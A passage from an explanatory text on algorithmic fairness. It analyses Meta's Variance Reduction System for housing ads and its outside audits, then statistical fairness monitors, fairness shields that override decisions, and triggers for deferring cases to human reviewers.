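where the estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 4 and a quality score of 0.02, and Meta predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. The ad is worth 0.14 when the user is a woman and 0.10 when the user is a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.12 in both cases, only women see the housing ad.

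### Measuring the gap

The VRS compares two distributions of impressions, an impression being one display of an ad to one user. The eligible ratio is the target. To calculate it, Meta takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days, and weights each of them by the number of ads they saw:

$$e_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in E \cap g} m_u}{\sum_{u \in E} m_u}$$

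Here $E$ is the eligible audience, $g$ is a group and $m_u$ is the number of impressions user $u$ received from all advertisers. The delivery ratio $d_g$ is the share of this ad's impressions that went to group $g$. The settlement calls the distance between the two "variance", although it isn't the variance of statistics textbooks:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

It is a Wasserstein distance in which moving an impression between any two groups costs the same. Meta calculates it separately for gender, with two groups, and for race, with four. A hypothetical ad might look like this:

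| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| African American | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.20, and the variance is half of that, 0.10. To match the target, Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from White users to users in the other groups.

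An ad with a variance of 0.10 met the looser of the settlement's two limits even though African American users received 40% fewer impressions than their eligible share. Relative to eligible shares, they received impressions at 0.51 times the rate of White users, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Variance is especially weak at detecting disparities for small groups. It would still have been 0.10 if the ad had reached nobody in the "Other" group and the Hispanic and African American shares had matched their eligible shares.

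Weighting by past impressions also affects the target. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible, and each woman saw twice as many ads last month as each man. The eligible ratio is then one third men and two thirds women, so an ad that reached all 200 people once would have a variance of 0.17. The weighting has some logic, because heavy users give Meta more chances to show them any ad. But Meta's own delivery system produced those past impressions. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that the goal should not depend on earlier delivery at all.

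### Moving the bids

Once an ad is running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals and multiplies the bid to make the ad more or less likely to win particular auctions. In the example above, a multiplier of 1.3 for men would raise the ad's value from 0.10 to 0.124, enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.8 for women would lower it from 0.14 to 0.116, and the ad would lose. Either change narrows the gap, but raising the bid wins impressions the ad would otherwise have lost, probably at a higher price, while lowering it only takes impressions away.

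Advertisers can't tell which of these happened. They usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta doesn't report the multipliers or their effect on cost.

A machine-learning model chooses the direction of each adjustment. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's gender or race. The summary must contain some information about both, because adjustments unrelated to gender or race couldn't change each group's share of the audience.

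### Estimated race and added noise

Meta takes gender from users' profiles. According to Guidehouse, it keeps neither self-reported nor inferred race in its user database, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a zip code area:

$$\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times \Pr(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

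Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and one area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Someone with that surname in that area has an 80% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a user to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count all such users as Black and be wrong about a fifth of them. As with a lender that guesses its applicants' groups, closing the gap between the estimated groups can leave a gap between the real ones.

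Meta then adds random noise to the count of impressions for each estimated racial group. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to identify individuals from the totals. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the system should make an ad's actual audience resemble its eligible audience while respecting people's privacy. Austin also wrote that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but that Meta could not wait for a consensus.

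Imana and colleagues doubt the privacy argument because anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate with BISG. That is a fair objection to treating the estimate as secret, but noisy counts also make it harder to work out which ads a particular person saw.

The noise makes the measurements less accurate. When the two distributions match exactly, noise can only push the measured distance up from zero, so on average it should make Meta's results look worse. As expected, in a test with invented data in Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, partly because so many of the invented ads were close to the limit. In the 2024 test, the same share rose slightly, from 53.5% to 54.1%, but one ad's measured variance still ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% over 30 runs on identical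 impressions.

It is unclear who knows how much noise Meta adds. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share the amount in its public documents or with the reviewer. But Guidehouse reports that Meta's January 2023 agreement with the government defines the parameters.

### The targets and the reviewer

The agreement sets a minimum share of housing ads, called coverage, that must have a variance of at most 10%, and a second minimum share for a variance of at most 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table compares the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024.

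| Limit on variance | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and had improved since early 2023, when 75.6% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within 10% for race. Neither set of results includes the same ads delivered without the VRS, so the results don't show how much the system contributed.

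Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied and got the same coverage figures as Meta. To test the steps that produce those totals, it created 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional ads and compared Meta's processing of them with its own. Meta's sampling of eligible users looked random, and Meta's and Guidehouse's versions of BISG largely agreed. As a worst case, Guidehouse counted every ad with a doubtful sample or inconsistent totals as a failure. Coverage fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and Meta still met the targets.

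All of this was useful for catching calculation errors. But Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions and ran no ads of its own, so it couldn't establish that the totals matched what people saw. It also received no information on costs. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes.

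### An outside test with paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system, using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They ran two copies of each ad and declared one as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each of the six ads three times for each of two attributes, giving 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

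The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They targeted the two copies at different lists so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Meta reports viewers' locations but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers took only Black voters from some media markets and only White voters from the others. They could then infer viewers' race from their location.

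| Variance | Gender, 18 pairs | Race, 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the VRS | Below 5% in 15 | Above 10% in all 18 |
| With the VRS | Lower in some cases | Below 10% in all 18, below 5% in 15 |

The system clearly worked for race, but there was little gender imbalance to correct. Fifteen of the undeclared ads, or 83%, were below 5%, close to the settlement's target of 84.5% for larger ads. These ads weren't for housing, so they are only weak evidence that the gender targets were easy to meet.

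Meta doesn't publish eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This favours the VRS, because its ads will tend to be near their own average. But the averages (42% Black and 45% male) were close to the shares among the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts (43% and 45%), which makes the problem less serious.

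With the VRS on, however, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. The researchers give no margin of error for either figure. Declaring an ad as housing might also change its delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS, and the study's estimate of the system's effect would include any such change.

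Without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black users. The VRS reduced their number because it moves an ad's audience toward the demographic ratio of eligible users, whichever group is overrepresented. In four of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad, an outcome called leveling down. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a corresponding number. These comparisons show that leveling down can happen, but six from a single ad are too few to tell how often it does.

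In October 2023 Meta extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 43% to 44% when they declared it as housing and 60% to 65% when they declared nothing. The variance stayed above 10%. They tried only one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta set looser limits for the voluntary version. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, had told ProPublica after the settlement that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will", not feasibility.

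### What the settlement allowed

Imana and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the settlement's terms, and all of them would remain even if Meta's figures were perfectly accurate.

The terms count impressions instead of people. If the target is an equal split between men and women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The researchers recommend counting the people an ad reaches.

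Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet its targets on small ads and leave the largest uncorrected. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 US political ads, whose impression figures are public, and assumed that housing ads follow a similar pattern. The rule for race lets 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and the biggest 19% of ads in their sample accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.

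They present this as a loophole and don't claim that Meta used it. Meta's reported coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, whereas neglecting larger ads would have made it lower. However, the upper category ranges from small local ads to the very largest, so it could hide low coverage among the largest ads. Guidehouse had the impressions and variance for each ad and could have checked this by calculating the share of impressions that came from ads within the limit.

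Third, they object that the terms don't prevent leveling down. Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most, as in the auction example, without showing it to anyone new. They suggest requiring that an ad receive at least as many impressions with the VRS as without it. Meta would then have to find additional viewers, and someone would have to pay for them.

Ebadolahi, writing for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system covers only gender and race, and measures each separately. Suppose an audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. An ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance on both measures.

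### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to find out whether the higher cost was unavoidable. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the split campaigns reached more Black, White, male and female users, at a lower cost per person.

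This is good evidence that Meta's design costs more than it has to, but weaker evidence that splitting could replace the VRS. The researchers plot the results without giving an average gain, and they report reach and cost for the split campaigns but not variance. They also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. If an impression cost twice as much for women as for men, equal spending would mean that two thirds of the impressions went to men, giving a variance of 0.17 against a target of equal shares.

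Advertisers couldn't use the method themselves for housing ads, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by race or sex. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget for the advertiser, using the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS. The advertiser could then see how much of the budget went to each group, which isn't visible with the bid multipliers.

### After court oversight

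The settlement required Meta to report every four months until court oversight ended, which was due to happen on 27 June 2026. The January 2025 version of the Justice Department's case page lists five reviews, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. In July 2026, Meta's page still had no update later than December 2023. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket showed no entry after the January 2023 order that adopted the targets, and so no request to extend them.

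Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced whether the system kept running after June 2026, or with what limits. The settlement's targets and reporting duties applied only for its term, so Meta could have loosened the limits without telling anyone. Outsiders can still test for this by running paired campaigns, if Meta's advertising tools continue to allow them. At $40 a pair, the ads for all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

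## Watching live decisions and overriding them

Meta's system measures an ad's audience while the ad is running and adjusts its bids in response. A lender can monitor its loan decisions in the same way, whether or not it automates the response. A fairness monitor just raises an alert when the gap between groups passes a set limit, while a fairness shield changes individual decisions.

### From a stream of decisions to an alert

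Suppose the lender has adopted group thresholds that approve 55% of each group, and it wants to find out quickly if that stops being true. The monitor reads a stream of records, each containing an applicant's group and the decision. It doesn't need to store them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the update for a running rate, where $x_t$ is 1 if the $t$-th applicant in a group gets a loan and 0 if not:

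$$R_t = \frac{x_t + (t-1)\,R_{t-1}}{t}$$

If group B's approval rate is 0.55 after 100 applicants and the group's next applicant gets a loan, the rate rises to 56/101, or 0.554. Subtracting B's rate from group A's gives the estimated gap. The monitor puts a confidence interval around this estimate, compares it with a limit such as 0.10, and sends an alert if the result meets its alert rule, after which someone has to find the cause.

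The interval is there because small samples produce large gaps by chance. If the lender looks at 100 applicants per group each week and both true rates are 0.55, the standard deviation of the observed gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} = 0.070$$

By the normal approximation, a gap above 0.10 in either direction will appear in about 16% of weeks, or about eight times a year. The exact figure is about 14% for a gap above 0.10 and 18% for a gap of at least 0.10, because applicants come in whole numbers. With 1,000 applicants per group, the standard deviation is 0.022 and a gap that large would appear in about seven windows in a million, but this lender would need ten weeks to collect that many applicants.

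### Three alert rules

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a monitor that checks each window of data separately. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the tool in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*. It launched in December 2020 and measures bias in training data, finished models and live decisions. For live decisions, it uses a bootstrap: it draws many random samples from the window's records and recalculates the bias each time to see how much it varies. According to AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the tool raises an alert only if the whole confidence interval lies outside the allowed range.

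With 100 applicants per group and a 95% interval, the lender gets an alert only when the observed gap reaches about 0.24. False alerts fall from 16% of windows to less than 0.1%. But a real gap of 0.15 would trigger an alert in only about 11% of windows, so the lender would wait nine weeks on average for an alert.

AWS also reads too much into the absence of an alert. If Clarify's interval overlaps the allowed range, AWS takes this to mean that the true gap is likely to be within the range. Suppose the lender observes a gap of 0.20, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34. The interval overlaps the allowed range, but most of it is above the 0.10 limit. The lender has too little data to be sure whether the true gap is within the range.

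A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, reacts faster to a small, steady gap because it carries evidence over from one window to the next. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a limit of 0.10 plus a slack of 0.01. In the standard form of the method, with $g_k$ for the size of the gap in window $k$, the running total is

$$S_k = \max\big(0,\; S_{k-1} + g_k - 0.10 - 0.01\big)$$

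and an alert follows when $S_k$ passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 per window, so the total goes from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.12 and triggers an alert in the third window. A gap of 0.25 triggers one immediately, a gap of 0.12 takes 11 windows, and a gap of 0.105 never does.

The paper tested this monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, taken from a wider test of group thresholds in eight domains. Each simulation started with the gap that remained after the thresholds were adjusted, then moved it in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original level.

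| When the alert came | Combinations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within two readings of deployment | 9 | The adjustment had left the gap above 0.10 |
| Seven or eight readings into the drift | 5 | The gap had started below 0.10 and then grew |
| Never | 7 | Too little excess built up |

One of the seven gaps that never triggered an alert rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but too late for its excess over the limit to build up enough to trigger one. The five alerts during the drift all came from the same law-school data. Six of the nine early alerts came from COMPAS and census data, where tiny groups determined the size of the gap. The COMPAS test set had only one Native American defendant. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, one of those six gaps would have been below the limit. Another would have been 0.114, which adds 0.004 per reading and would take 26 readings to trigger an alert. The lender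 therefore has to choose a minimum group size as well as a limit. The paper simulated drifts of preset sizes and observed none in a live system, so its results provide little evidence of how often such alerts would be useful.

The third rule allows for repeated checking. If an interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time, and the lender calculates one from fresh data every month, the chance of at least one wrong interval in a year is 46%. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish monitors that are correct with a given probability at any single time (pointwise) from those that are correct at every time at once (time-uniform). As Cano and colleagues point out, a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at some point. For an error probability $\delta$, they give these margins around a single rate:

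$$\varepsilon_{\text{pointwise}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}} \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{uniform}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\big(2\ln(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}) + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{t}}$$

The pointwise margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as in the release test. The lender again adds the margins for its two rates, each with a 2.5% chance of error.

| Applicants per group so far | Margin on the gap, pointwise | Margin on the gap, time-uniform |
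|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

To confirm that an observed gap of 0.15 reflects a true gap above 0.10, the lender needs a margin under 0.05. That takes about 3,500 applicants per group with the pointwise formula and about 16,600 with the time-uniform one. But the time-uniform formula lets the lender check the gap after every decision and act on the first alert, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

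| Rule, with 100 applicants per group in each window | False alerts if the true rates are equal | Average wait if the true gap is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap above 0.10 | 16% of windows | 1 or 2 windows |
| Whole 95% interval above 0.10 | Under 0.1% of windows | 9 windows |
| CUSUM | Roughly once in 200 windows | 3 windows |
| Time-uniform interval above 0.10 | At most a 5% chance, ever | About 166 windows |

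CUSUM offers the best balance for this lender. A time-uniform interval suits a regulator or a court better, because a false accusation would do serious harm and the regulator may have millions of decisions to analyze.

### When the rates themselves change

The formulas above assume each group's approval rate stays constant. Suppose the lender has seen 10,000 applicants per group with no gap, and then a gap of 0.15 opens. An average over the whole history won't reach 0.10 until another 20,000 applicants per group have arrived. Separate windows and CUSUM don't have this problem, because they use the gap in each new window.

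Slow swings can also cause false alarms. Cano and colleagues describe a system that tosses one of two coins and rarely switches between them. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single coin would report a bias with high confidence long before the first switch. Something similar could happen at a lender that gets its applicants from one broker for months and then from another.

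Henzinger and colleagues allow for such patterns by modelling the system as a Markov chain, in which the next event depends on the current state. The user supplies an upper limit on the mixing time $\tau$, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current one. For a simple rate, the margin is $3\sqrt{\tau}$ times as wide as the pointwise margin above. With a mixing time of 10, the monitor would need 90 times as much data for the same precision. Their monitors took less than a millisecond per update.

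An earlier paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), describes a monitor that tracks the gap in average credit scores between groups as the lender's own decisions change it. A repaid loan raises a borrower's score and a default lowers it, so lending to people who can't repay may widen the gap. If each repayment adds one point to a borrower's score, it adds $1/N$ to the average of a group of $N$ people. The monitor uses these known changes to update its estimate after every loan. This works only if the user knows how much each event changes the average, which is easier with a published scoring formula than with something like household wealth.

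### Specifying what to watch

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool in which the user writes the rule to be monitored almost as a formula. A one-line rule for demographic parity triggers a warning when the approval probabilities for groups A and B differ by more than a set tolerance. The user can restrict the calculation to a moving time window, add conditions such as "given that the person repaid", and plot the rates as they change.

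Users can also specify a prior, a starting guess that is weighted as if it came from a chosen number of earlier cases. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 20, three approvals out of three would typically give an estimated approval rate of 13/23, or 0.57, instead of 1. This prevents alerts based on the most extreme early estimates. But the example rules compare an estimate directly with a limit, without a confidence interval, so a user who chose short windows would still get many false alerts.

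Baumeister and colleagues applied the tool to Google Play's content moderation in December 2025, using an EU database in which large platforms must record their decisions. Software made over 90% of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that the platform may have too few moderators who are fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern fits this explanation, but the database doesn't record which decisions were wrong, so a higher share of automated decisions isn't necessarily worse for users.

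### Why error-rate gaps are harder to watch

A monitor can calculate a gap in approval rates as soon as the lender decides. To calculate a gap in true positive rates, it needs data on who would have repaid, which may take years to collect. In their COMPAS example, Baumeister and colleagues had to write a rule that checks whether each defendant reoffends within two years. If a new version of the model made the error rates less equal, a monitor using this rule wouldn't have complete results for the first defendants for two years, and by then the model might no longer be in use.

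The lender also has no outcomes for the people it refused. If a monitor used only approved loans, every known repayer in its data would have received one, so the true positive rate would be 100% in both groups and the gap would be zero. The real gap under the lender's original threshold was 22 points. The monitor could still check predictive parity, a different criterion that needs outcomes only for approved applicants.

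The lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and use their repayments to estimate the missing outcomes. This costs money, and some of those borrowers will default. Even with complete outcomes, true positive rates are based on fewer people than approval rates. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error of the lender's gap would be 8.7 points for true positive rates, compared with 6.7 for approval rates.

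Researchers who study monitoring often assume that these difficulties don't arise. Henzinger and colleagues observe repayment only for approved loans, as a real lender would, but for simplicity they assume that borrowers repay or default at the moment of the decision.

### After the alert

Suppose B's approval rate falls from 55% to 43% and the monitor sends an alert. The lender's team should first check that the records are right, since a new application form that leaves the group field blank for some people could create a gap by itself. The team can then run last month's model and thresholds on this month's applicants. If B's rate is still 43%, the applicants have changed. If it goes back to 55%, a change to the model or thresholds caused the drop, and the lender can reverse that change and reopen the affected files.

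Monitoring software generally leaves this work to the operator. Clarify records each violation it detects in a file, according to AWS's *Bias Drift Violations*, and somebody has to read the file. AWS closed Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*.

None of these monitoring studies follows a live alert through to an investigation. They use simulations or, for Google Play, a month of stored records. Amsterdam halted a pilot of a model for detecting welfare fraud after a planned evaluation of the results, not in response to an alert. It is therefore hard to say how often alerts lead operators to find and fix a real problem.

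### Shields with a fixed horizon

A shield can override a model's decisions as they are made. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that guarantees the gap between groups will be within a set limit after a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing it. It then keeps or flips the recommendation so as to meet the limit with the lowest expected total penalty.

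The calculation uses dynamic programming, which starts at the end and works backwards. Let $v$ be the lowest expected cost from a given point onward. At the horizon,

$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gap is within the limit} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and at any earlier point,

$$v = \sum_{\text{next case}} \Pr(\text{next case}) \times \min\big(v_{\text{keep}},\; v_{\text{flip}} + c\big)$$

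where $c$ is the cost of a flip. The infinite cost rules out any choice that could make the limit impossible to meet.

Suppose the horizon is 20 applicants and the limit on the gap in approval rates is 0.10. After 18 applicants, 6 of 10 people in A and 4 of 8 in B have loans. The next applicant is in B, and the model recommends refusing her. If the shield let the refusal stand and the last applicant came from A, B would have 4 loans out of 9 and A would have 6 or 7 out of 11, a gap of at least 0.101. The shield therefore approves the applicant from B, after which any decision on the last applicant will meet the limit.

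Now suppose the 19th applicant is in A instead, and the model recommends approval. Assume the last applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and the model approves 60% of A and 40% of B. If the shield keeps the approval, there is a 60% chance it will have to flip the last decision. Refusing the applicant would take one flip now and an average of 0.3 later, so the shield lets the approval stand.

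The shield needs only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, not a record of each applicant, which keeps the calculation manageable. For 100 applicants it took about a second. Cano and colleagues assume that the shield is given the correct probability of each kind of case. If those probabilities are wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the shield may flip more decisions than necessary.

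They tested the shields on four standard datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, with limits from 0.05 to 0.20. Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44% of runs for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, and with a shield they never broke it. At a limit of 0.10, the loss of accuracy ranged from about zero to 9% for demographic parity and from 2% to 60% for equal opportunity. The loss for equal opportunity was above 8% on most of the tasks, which makes it hard to accept Cano and colleagues' description of the loss as small in most cases. The equal-opportunity shield also requires each person's true outcome right after the decision, so a lender couldn't use it.

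The 44% also overstates how unfair the models were. Suppose a model has a true approval rate of 55% in both groups and decides on 50 people from each. Chance alone would produce a gap above 0.10 in more than a quarter of runs, and a shield would flip decisions to correct it. Cano and colleagues justify applying a limit to short sequences by noting that regulators usually assess fairness after a fixed time or at regular intervals. If the regulator allowed for sampling error, many of those flips would be unnecessary.

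Meeting the limit in every period doesn't guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose one period has 1 applicant from group A and 49 from group B, all refused, and the next has 49 from A and 1 from B, all approved. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period but 0.96 across both. A "dynamic" shield avoids this by recalculating its plan at the start of each period from the full history. Over ten periods of 50 people, it kept demographic parity within the limit in every run, while reusing the same plan did so in 96% of runs.

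### Energy shields

A fixed-horizon shield may do nothing for a long time and then start overriding decisions when the limit is close. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace this with a random flip whose probability rises as the gap grows. The probability comes from an energy function $\zeta$, a bowl-shaped curve that is zero at a chosen pivot $\kappa$. One option is

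$$\zeta(m) = \rho\left(1 - e^{-\sigma (m - \kappa)^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the running gap, A's approval rate minus B's, and $\rho$ and $\sigma$ set the height and steepness of the curve. When $m$ is above the pivot, the shield flips approvals in A and refusals in B with probability $\zeta(m)$, and leaves other decisions alone. Below the pivot it does the reverse.

Take the lender's original model, which approves 70% of A and 40% of B. The model keeps pulling the gap toward 0.30 and the shield pushes it toward the pivot, so it settles in between. To make it settle at a target $m^*$ below the model's own gap $d$, the curve must satisfy

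$$\zeta(m^*) = \frac{d - m^*}{1 + d}$$

For a target of zero, that is 0.30/1.30, or 0.23. The pivot has to lie beyond the target, because a shield whose pivot was at zero would stop pushing there. A pivot of −0.10, with $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 26.2$, gives these values:

| Running gap | Flip probability | Approval rate for the next applicant in A | Approval rate for the next applicant in B |
|---|---|---|---|
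| 0.10 | 0.65 | 25% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 39% | 67% |
| 0 | 0.23 | 54% | 54% |
| −0.05 | 0.06 | 66% | 44% |
| −0.10 | 0 | 70% | 40% |

In the long run, the gap is guaranteed to converge to the target with probability 1. If the groups are the same size, the shield will then be flipping 15% of all decisions, and it will have to continue until the model changes. It doesn't use scores to choose which decisions to flip, so it rejects strong applicants in A as readily as borderline ones. Accuracy would fall from 70% to about 64%, compared with 67% under group thresholds.

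The short-term guarantee is an upper bound on the chance that the gap is outside a given interval after $t$ decisions, and the bound shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. But the theorem covers only intervals that include the model's own gap. This lender's model has a gap of 0.30, so the theorem can't guarantee that the gap will stay within 0.10. With an interval from −0.40 to 0.40, the bound falls below 5% only after about 1,500 decisions. The convergence result is more useful here. In the simplest setting, with a single approval rate, it also holds when the shield must estimate the model's rate from past decisions. If that rate keeps changing, a steep enough curve can still keep the long-run average within an interval, but not at a single value.

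Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with the earlier shields on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model, with 500 people in each run.

| Shield | Average gap at the end | Average flips per 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Fixed plan, reused each period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic plan | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield flipped about 5% of decisions on average, though the number ranged from almost none to 41 per run. It ended with the smallest gap, but it also had a long-run target of 0.075, while the others had a limit of 0.15. An operator who only needs to stay below 0.15 could use the dynamic plan and flip about a quarter as many decisions.

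### An outcome that depends on earlier applicants

With any of these shields, a person's result depends partly on who applied before. Under the energy shield above, an applicant in A whom the model would approve is certain to get a loan when the running gap is −0.10, but has only a 35% chance when it is 0.10. The lotteries used for equalized odds give everyone in the same group and score band the same chance, whereas under a shield the chance changes with every decision. A lender that explained a refusal honestly would have to mention other people's applications. An applicant who knew the running gap could also gain by waiting until it was more favorable.

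Neither paper on shields answers this objection directly. The ethics statement in *Energy Shields for Fairness* calls the ethical considerations minimal because the work is largely theoretical and uses standard datasets. In the 2024 paper, Cano and colleagues suggest two changes that would reduce the problem. The first is to penalize flips more heavily when the model is confident, so that the shield mostly changes borderline cases, although their experiments penalized every flip equally. The second is to have the shield adjust the model's recommendations before a human expert makes the decision. The expert could then correct an unreasonable flip, but the shield could no longer guarantee the limit on the gap.

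A stronger reply is that order matters in many ordinary decisions. A lender with money for 110 loans has to refuse the next applicant after making them, however good that applicant is. Cano and colleagues give the example of a company in a bilingual country hiring a customer service team that needs a balance of speakers of both languages. If the team already has plenty of speakers of one language, the next speaker of the other is more useful to it. Lending differs from this hiring example because whether one person will repay doesn't depend on which group the previous applicants came from.

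## Choosing which cases go to a person

Deferral passes doubtful cases to a person instead of replacing one automatic decision with another, as a shield does. The operator has to choose the rule that picks those cases, called a trigger, and the choice affects both accuracy and the gap between groups.

### Triggers

The simplest reason to refer a case to a person is low model confidence. A score of 0.8 or 0.2 means the model's estimated chance of being right is 80%, and a score of 0.6 or 0.4 means it is 60%. A lender that wants at least 70% confidence would refer everyone who scored 0.6 or 0.4.

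Another trigger for human review is a score close to the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this picks the same people as a trigger based on uncertainty about repayment, but with a threshold of 0.7 it doesn't. Repayment is most uncertain for an applicant who scores 0.5, yet the refusal is clear because the score is well below 0.7. For an applicant who scores 0.72, a small error in the score could reverse the decision.

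A lender can also refer anyone whose decision would change if their protected attribute were different. The lender's original rule ignores group membership, so this test would refer nobody, despite the 30-point gap in approvals. Under the group thresholds that approve 55% of each group, everyone who scores 0.4 or 0.6 would have a different chance of a loan in the other group, so the test would refer 100 of the 200 applicants. The test also changes only the protected attribute, though some of a person's other features might have been different too. A fuller test needs a causal model of how those features arise, and O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that experts often disagree about such models.

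Finally, the lender can train several equally accurate models on random resamples of its data and refer people on whom they disagree. Cooper and colleagues (2024) measure disagreement by the chance that two of the models, picked at random, give different answers. If $k_1$ of $k$ models approve and $k_0$ refuse, this is

$$\frac{2\,k_0\,k_1}{k\,(k-1)}$$

The measure is 0.47 when ten models split 7 to 3 and 0.20 when they split 9 to 1. It identifies people whose result depends on which model the lender happened to deploy. It misses anyone whom all ten models score at 0.55, because all ten approve.

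The disagreement measure can also be unstable. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) varied the depth of the decision trees in their models, a setting with many equally valid values. For the person most affected, the disagreement measure had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale that ends at about 0.5. An estimate taken directly from one model's probability, on a similar scale, had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.13. If cases are referred based on disagreement, the choice can therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to the applicant.

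### Learning to defer

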